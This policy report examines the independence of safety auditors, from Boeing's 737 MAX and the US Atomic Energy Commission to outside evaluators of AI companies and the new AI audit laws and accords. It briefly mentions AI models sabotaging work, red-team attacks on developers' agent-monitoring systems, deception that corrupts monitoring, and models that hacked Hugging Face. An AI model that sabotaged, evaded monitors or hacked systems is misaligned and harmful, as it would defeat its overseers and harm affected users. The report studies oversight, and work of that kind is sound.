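An airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA delegates much of this work to employees of the manufacturer, called authorised representatives. They check the design on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them and has a lot of influence over their careers.

Boeing's authorised representatives worked on the 737 MAX, which Boeing was under pressure to deliver quickly because of competition from Airbus. The aircraft had a new program called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered the program on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

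The House Transportation Committee (2020) found several cases in which authorised representatives had not told the FAA about possible safety problems. Business Jet Traveler reported that one representative raised concerns within Boeing, their employer, in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and that Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. Under the IEEE definition of managerial independence, the representative would have reported the concerns to the FAA at the same time as to Boeing.

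Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would need no more than four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result.

It might not have been enough for the FAA to do all the checks itself. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. The FAA responded that its certification processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

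In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept authorised representatives but gave the FAA more control over them. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses for the role, and managers may not interfere with that person's work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about their designs.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

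Sometimes the same organisation both promotes an industry and checks it. In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The commission's safety staff had a reason to be lenient even without bribes or threats to hire someone else, because they worked for an organisation that wanted more reactors, and strict safety rules make reactors slower and more expensive to build.

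During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work. By 1974, supporters of nuclear power also wanted to separate safety regulation from promotion of the industry. They may have realised that a safety licence from the industry's own promoter would reassure few people.

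Conflict of interest was only part of the reason for the split, though. In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), its report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Government Operations acknowledged "a basic conflict" between regulating the industry and developing technology for it, but gave as much attention to the energy shortage. President Nixon wanted a single agency to lead energy research, built around the commission's laboratories, and this plan put the regulators in an agency of their own. His 1971 plan would have moved control of the commission's research funding but otherwise left the commission unchanged.

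President Ford signed the Act in October 1974, and the two new agencies opened the following January. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the department and the NRC both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

The separation was incomplete. NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that the agency does not regulate defence nuclear facilities. The department that makes nuclear weapons therefore also oversees safety at its own weapons plants. Staff can also keep their old habits long after a new agency has formally removed a conflict of interest. The NRC grew out of the old commission's regulatory division, and after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC's work.

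### Why regulators still use insiders

Regulators have good reasons to rely on the companies they regulate. Boeing's engineers know a new aircraft better than any visiting inspector does, and they can check a part while colleagues are still designing it. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do the work itself. Gujarat's board regulated about 20,000 plants, and private auditors gave it far more measurements than its own inspectors could have taken, although many were made up.

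An auditor who has worked with the same managers for 15 years, however, may find it hard to accuse them of fraud. One common proposal is to make companies change their audit firm every few years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, recommended this to Congress when it was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress instead required audit firms to replace only the partner in charge of an audit every five years, which lets the firm keep its knowledge of the client.

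The evidence for requiring companies to change their whole audit firm is weak. GAO studied the idea for Congress in 2003 and concluded that it might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent, given the extra cost and the loss of knowledge about the client. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of companies' reported earnings there was lower in a new auditor's first three years than in later ones.

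Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three years at the same plant, but false reports were still common. The limit did little good because the plant chose the next auditor, who had the same reason to please it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, a regulator could assign one for several years. The auditor would then not depend on the client for its next contract.

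### Four design choices

All these arrangements involve the same four choices: who selects the checker, who pays, who sees the findings and who checks the checker.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The plant and the regulator | The regulator, mostly on paper |
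| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund, at a fixed price | The plant and the regulator | Engineering colleges |
| US company audits since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Directors, with a published opinion for investors | An oversight board |
| US aircraft certification since 2020 | The manufacturer, with FAA approval | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and the FAA | The FAA |

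A random draw is the most direct way to stop a company from choosing a lenient checker. It works best when there are many competent checkers, as in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. A young field such as AI auditing may not have enough checkers. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment in national rules for environmental audits. But it also listed audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which could let companies choose their own auditors again if officials interpret it loosely.

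Who controls the auditor's fee matters more than who pays it. Gujarat's plants have still paid for their audits since 2015, but they can no longer offer more for a favourable report or refuse to pay for an unfavourable one. Listed companies in the US similarly fund the audit oversight board through a compulsory levy. The Indian ministry left fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues for pooling fees, because auditors tend to become lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients.

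The findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. Gujarat's board received every audit report but thought them unreliable and barely looked at them. Manufacturers then went to court to end the audits, arguing partly that the board never used them. In 2010 the High Court refused and told the board to put the data to "meaningful use" instead of letting it "collect dust", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

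Checking the checkers can be fairly cheap, because repeating a random sample of their work makes every report risky to falsify. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the measurements. The colleges had no reason to protect the auditors at first, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the two might start to collude if the system ran for longer than two years. Repeat checks also work better for measurements than for judgements. A second sample of waste water can show that the first reading was invented. But much of auditing accounts or certifying an aircraft is a matter of judgement, and a second expert's disagreement doesn't show that the first was dishonest.

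## How independent are the outside auditors of AI companies?

METR, a non-profit that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, takes no money from AI companies. It therefore avoids the worst problem of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who depended on the factories for their fees. But a court order required every Gujarat factory to admit an auditor, while an AI company can usually refuse one. Nobody outside the company can test a model before its release without the company's permission, and a company that dislikes an auditor's report can refuse access the next time.

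### Who pays, who grants access and who can block a report

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European Union's AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

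The companies do let METR use their models for free, which can be worth a lot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that thieves stole one of METR's access keys and, in three weeks, used credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. An unnamed developer had donated the credits and could presumably have stopped doing so at any time.

METR has gradually gained control over what it publishes. It did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody should describe it as having "audited" either model. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google,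 Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though each could still decide which of its own secrets appeared in it.

Each company could also leave the pilot without the public hearing about it, at any point before it approved the use of its secrets. This is a more serious weakness than the redactions. METR promised to tell readers when a company had removed something important, but readers would not know if a company had withdrawn after reading a damning private report.

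METR openly says it offered these terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this need affected the pilot's design and some of its decisions about what to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, which is ordinary caution. But it also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and a customer or regulator would probably find those comparisons very useful.

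Commercial testers are harder to describe because their contracts are usually secret. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers and outside evaluators typically negotiate confidential terms case by case, and that developers sometimes don't name the evaluators. When an assessment involves non-public information, the developer can strongly influence its timing, scope and publication. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements, but this is unusual. Clients normally pay commercial testers, so a developer may control a tester's fee as well as its access.

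Accountants treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. AI auditors would struggle to meet such a limit because there are so few leading developers. A firm that audited only these developers would need at least seven of them, all paying equal fees, to keep each one below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher in AI, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit.

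*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would bring the founding members together. The fund would stop a company from bargaining with its own auditor over the fee. But Gujarat combined its central fund with random assignment of auditors, which this proposal would also need. Each company would also still decide which auditors to let in.

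Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the institutes' budgets don't depend on AI developers. They have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But they too have relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, on terms the public rarely sees.

Government institutes also have their own reasons to withhold information. UK AISI summarises a paper in which Canada's institute argues that evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method but leave out details that could help an attacker, such as data about biological weapons. This is sensible, but readers can't always tell whether an institute left something out for safety or because a developer asked it to.

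A government may also want its country's AI industry to succeed, as Congress wanted nuclear power to succeed when it created the Atomic Energy Commission. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists supporting "confident adoption" of AI as one reason for developing shared evaluation methods. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the network doesn't license anything, and honest tests are a good way to earn confidence. But an institute with that aim could find it awkward to publish a result that put people off using AI. The UK institute also helps to fund METR, so the two are not entirely separate checks on a developer.

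### What would count as an audit?

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a process in which an independent outsider verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, someone who tests a model as an ordinary customer and publishes the score has made a useful assessment but hasn't carried out an audit.

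They want auditors to look at the whole company because an auditor can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company's risks, which they call an abstraction error. The auditor might examine the flagship product while staff use an internal version with far more permissions. The company might relax a safety filter a week after the audit. Two components might be safe alone but dangerous together. The public product might be well defended while the computers that store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are easy to break into.

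To show how much trust an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | One system's answers and written reasoning, with its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
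| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews with staff across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model; any process or decision the auditor asks about; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
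| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and the hardware, with inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion; tampering by hardware suppliers |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would have taken most of the company's claims about itself on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that it had followed its own rules for releasing the model. At AAL-4, and only at that level, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive, as inspectors do when they verify an arms-control treaty.

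Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 a million dollars or more, and the top two levels several million a year. These sums are small compared with METR's $71 million, though METR has many other uses for that money. At least at the lower levels, a lack of access or qualified people seems more likely to limit auditing than a lack of money.

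They judged current practice harshly as of December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, tested a model only once, and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. The developer often updated the model afterwards without inviting them back. Auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, although a few recent reviews had reached AAL-1. One of these was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of two of its models sabotaging its work or its customers' was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument.

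Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could reach AAL-2 by the middle of 2026 and, with enough investment, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. METR's pilot in early 2026 had some features of AAL-2. It covered companies rather than single products, and METR saw the models' raw reasoning and a good deal of internal information about how staff used them. But the pilot lasted one month, and an AAL-2 audit would take several months.

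Many of the people behind this framework would benefit from a larger market for audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head OpenAI's policy research and now runs AVERI, which he launched in January 2026 to promote such auditing. Several co-authors work for METR or for Apollo Research, another non-profit-style evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour. These interests are a reason to be more careful with their argument that private organisations should do most of the auditing, under public supervision, though not to doubt their first-hand account of how little access evaluators get. They argue that most governments can't hire enough experts or move fast enough, and that concentrating oversight in one institution would be unwise. Both points are fair, but the UK institute's work suggests that a government can build a capable team when it chooses to.

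### Minimum conditions for an independent evaluation

An evaluator who can't yet carry out a full audit can still insist on decent terms. In 2025 Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote a standard, AEF-1, for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, set out the first three conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question they like, and ideally can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how they present the results. Brundage and colleagues explain that, under the third condition, an evaluator should be free to decide what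 to measure, how to draw out the behaviour in question and what counts as a pass, and should not merely confirm the results the company reports from its own tests.

The transparency condition covers who carried out the evaluation, what it included, what access the evaluator lacked, and what limits the company placed on publication. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on the result.

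Disclosure is the easiest of these conditions to meet, and it affects the developer least. A reader who learns that the evaluator had four days and no access to the model's reasoning will rightly trust the report less, but disclosure does not give the evaluator more time or access. It also does nothing about evaluations that never lead to a report. METR disclosed the terms of its pilot, including the option to leave silently, but readers could not tell from the report whether any company had done so. A better rule would be to announce the participants at the start, so that everyone would notice if one dropped out.

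### Choosing the tests and running the machines

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who already have enough access to do the work. To work out how an evaluator gets that access and who can take it away, they distinguish two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that an evaluation depends on.

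They applied the distinction to three joint tests that the government institutes' network ran between November 2024 and July 2025, and recorded what each of the ten members did in each test. The first was a pilot, the second covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third covered AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves.

In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, for example, Singapore ran every test for ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for the people who labelled the answers, supplied the score calculator and led the analysis. Among the other members, Australia ran independent tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some of the tests in the third.

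Two members, Kenya and Canada, have no record of running a model in any of the three tests. Kenya's part in the design grew. In the multilingual test its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and in the agent test they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, something only one other member outside the leadership did. But one of the lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own method. Canada's similar position suggests that money doesn't fully explain these limited roles. Adan and colleagues add that the published records can't show whether either country wanted a bigger one.

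In the agent test, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network. Kenya's staff were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scoring tool. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the errors, and automated judges may do worse in these languages no matter who runs them.

None of the network's ten members had built the models they were testing, so all were independent of the builders, but they weren't independent of one another. A fault in the lead institute's scoring tool would affect every result that relied on it, however many institutes signed the report. Australia's independent tests, which involved fewer people, may have added more protection than having several more institutes sign the report.

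Adan and colleagues also studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa. African researchers who designed a project but didn't control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of how well models detect sentiment in text. In both, the researchers controlled the design and the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues admit that this link between control of infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The South African team had no outside funding and used its university's hardware and some rented computing, so independence need not be expensive when the model is available to everyone.

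Evaluators can't buy access to an unreleased model. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control because the donor can't easily take it back, but they treat free credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that measure, METR has a great deal of design authority because it invents its own tests, but it depends on the developers for much of its infrastructure.

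Evaluators also have to worry that a developer will read their tests as they run on its machines, and later train a model to pass them. In 2026 AVERI tried a remedy with Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most in cybersecurity tests and in tests by government bodies, whose questions may themselves be secret. Even with such an arrangement, the developer decides whether the test takes place.

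### The price of deep access

An auditor with more access has more to keep secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system that sorts information into six levels of secrecy. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made the model. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may see what the model writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They learn, among other things, not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out from a few such answers which models it does have access to.

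METR's staff may comment on AI companies using only public information. METR also asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as a claim that no lab has anything close to a certain ability, because people would take such a remark from METR as a leak. So if a company exaggerated the safety of an unreleased model, some of the few outsiders who knew better could say so only through METR's official publications.

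Companies have good reason to ask for such precautions, because attackers do target evaluators. Thieves stole the access key, which worked only for public models, and in May 2026 attackers probed METR's public systems. METR found no evidence that they reached anything sensitive in either case.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company takeovers, where a small "clean team" reads the other side's secrets and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, or on computers that the developer supplies and monitors. These last two measures protect secrets well, but they could let the developer see which files the auditor opens and guess what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that the developer can't watch, which is hard to reconcile with monitored computers. Secure hardware might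 eventually satisfy both sides. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system in which neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small models not in commercial use.

Auditors that depend on a company's goodwill do not necessarily go easy on it. The best evidence comes from METR's dealings with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and said it revealed little about the overall risk. Anthropic did not shut METR out after this criticism. METR later tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and published reviews of two sections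 of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November.

One company's tolerance of criticism doesn't settle whether auditors are independent, and Anthropic had invited the review. The Anthropic report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Outsiders also can't count the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make. The Gujarat experiment was able to measure this kind of restraint, but nobody has run a similar comparison on AI auditors.

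A rule from financial auditing would give AI auditors more leverage. If a client withholds important records without a good reason, its financial auditor qualifies its opinion or declines to give one, and investors notice. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. A company would then suffer for withholding records, which it doesn't if the auditor quietly withdraws. The rule will work only once customers or investors expect an audit or the law requires one. That may be starting to happen, since Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028.

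### Can outsiders replace the company's own testers?

The developers have set out their view of outside testing through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. The main reason it gives is that internal teams know their systems far better than outside assessors do.

Outside auditors can't replace a company's own safety testing, and hardly anyone disagrees. Brundage and colleagues make much the same point. An outsider who arrives a few weeks before release can't do the daily testing that goes on throughout training, and a company that left safety to its auditors would find its mistakes very late.

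The main disagreement is over who decides when outsiders come in and what they see. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors at the times and to the depth "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and give them only the minimum information they need. A developer that controls both choices can keep assessors away from whatever it would rather not discuss, perhaps without meaning to. The Forum especially wants to protect training data and model weights, which auditors would have to examine at the highest assurance levels. Limiting assessors to the minimum is reasonable only if someone other than the developer can determine what that minimum is. Auditors often learn what to ask for only after seeing something odd, which is why Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to widen an inquiry once it has begun.

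The Forum describes three jobs for outside assessors. In confirmation, they check the developer's own tests by repeating them or examining whether the results support the developer's conclusions. In robustness testing, they apply their own methods or try to break the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff the developer lacks, for instance by designing a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

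Of these, robustness testing probably does most to reduce shared blind spots, because the assessor doesn't start from the developer's idea of what to look for. A confirming assessor who accepts the developer's definition of danger will also accept any gap in it. The Forum recognises part of this problem when it notes that a review of methods can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the tests. But it also allows the developer's own staff to carry out open-ended robustness tests if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams whose work they are testing, which may be good internal practice but isn't an outside check.

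### Advising a developer and auditing it

Supplementation is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to checking. Suppose a firm designs a developer's test for biological weapons skills, and a year later is hired to confirm that the developer's tests are sound. The firm would be checking its own work, and if it found a serious flaw, it would have to admit that it had sold the developer a bad test.

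Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from other services such as consulting, as American accountants and European aviation certifiers must. However, their description of the four assurance levels includes strict separation from consulting only at AAL-3, which nobody has reached. It would make more sense to require it from AAL-1. An auditor at that level has to take much of what the company says on trust, so readers rely mostly on the auditor's judgment, and the rule is easy to follow compared with years of monitoring.

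Even a non-profit can end up auditing its own advice. METR helped develop the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable, and many AI companies have since adopted it. It also recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and later three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both. If METR later audits safeguards that follow its advice, it will have some stake in finding that the advice was good. Its position is much better than Arthur Andersen's was at Enron because it has no consulting fees to lose, but pride in its ideas could still bias its judgment.

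Banning all advice would go too far. An auditor who finds a flaw in a company's defences should tell the company, and Brundage and colleagues expect audit reports to include recommendations. A workable rule is that an auditor may describe the flaw and say what a repair must achieve, but a different organisation should design the repair if the auditor will later inspect it.

Independence is harder to achieve in a field with so few experts, many of whom have worked for the leading developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let some of these people take part, with limits. They say the head of an audit should own no shares directly in the company, and others on the team should disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job on an audit of that company but could not lead it.

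## What do laws and voluntary agreements require to be kept separate?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires AI companies to have their safety work checked by an outside party. Illinois has passed a law that will require this from 2028. The European Union's code of practice already calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions, and six companies have each promised the White House to hire an auditor by the end of the month. Under all of these arrangements, the company chooses its own evaluator or auditor.

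### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. A developer can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

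A company that signs the code tests its own models, but for each systemic risk it must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. It may do without them if its new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

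The exception for similar models avoids repeating a full evaluation after a minor update. But the company makes the comparison itself. If its tests miss a new ability, the model will look much like its predecessor, and the company can skip the outside evaluators who might have found the ability. The exception for failed searches could also reward a company for offering evaluators poor terms, since it could go ahead alone if they declined.

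The code has stronger rules on access. Companies must give outside evaluators enough information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on them. Companies send their own results to the Commission's AI Office, along with any reports from outside evaluators. They must also justify their choice of evaluators or explain why they used none.

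Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These are reserve powers for when the company's own information is insufficient or a serious risk appears. They could take both the evaluator's and the approver's roles away from the company.

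### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that both laws' main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

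Neither state requires an outside evaluator. A company has to disclose how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments, but it can report that none did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that both laws, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally rely on developers to assess themselves and disclose what they find. The same company can therefore still build, evaluate and approve a system, as long as it makes the required reports to the state.

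Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have much of the relevant expertise, and that a government that sets detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while the state collects evidence for later laws. But the paper also says that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The verification part of the approach is currently much less developed than the trust part. An official who reads a company's summary of its own test can tell whether the summary is consistent, but not whether the test was any good.

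California's whistleblower protection does more to separate duties than its reporting rules. An employee who finds a danger and gets no response from managers can go to the authorities without breaking a confidentiality agreement. This gives internal evaluators a little of what IEEE calls managerial independence. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Both states can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York up to $3 million for later ones.

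### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit whether it has complied with the rules on its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can insist that the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and take no notes.

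The auditor's report has to describe any serious departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish it, and may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. The state's emergency agency and attorney general get the same redacted copy. The law exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, yet DLA Piper could find nothing in it that explicitly entitles either office to one.

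It is also unclear whether a big consulting contract, like Arthur Andersen's with Enron, would count as a financial interest. If it doesn't, a firm could design a developer's safeguards and then audit them, as long as it disclosed the conflict.

A company that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalties as in New York. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have the audit, so a first penalty can't exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. It would also be no more than what Brundage and colleagues estimated an audit at the second AI Assurance Level would cost. A company would probably worry more about the bad publicity than the fine.

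### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses the Trump administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. First, the company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

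The board committee is the most useful part of the accord, because it gives checkers a way to reach directors who don't manage the product. Warnings can easily get lost below that level. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the committee is part of the company, and the accord gives no outside body the power to stop a release.

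The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
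- Also by 31 January, each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

None of these dates had passed when the White House announced them, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing an audit. The sequence is also awkward, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later check its own work.

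President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. He argued that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into" the models because they are so complex, and he praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

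Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the narrower criticism that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore keep their promise with audits that range from thorough to superficial. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

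| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outside checker | Who selects and pays | What the checker may see | Who learns the result | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but backed by the AI Act | Yes, with two exceptions | The company selects, and usually pays | Enough to evaluate each systemic risk | The company and the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
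| California SB 53 | In force | No | No rule | No rule | The state and the public, through the company's own reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No | No rule | No rule | The state and the public, through the company's own reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | The company | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The company in full; the state and the public with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
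| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Yes | The company | Unspecified | The board committee | No penalty |

### What the company still decides

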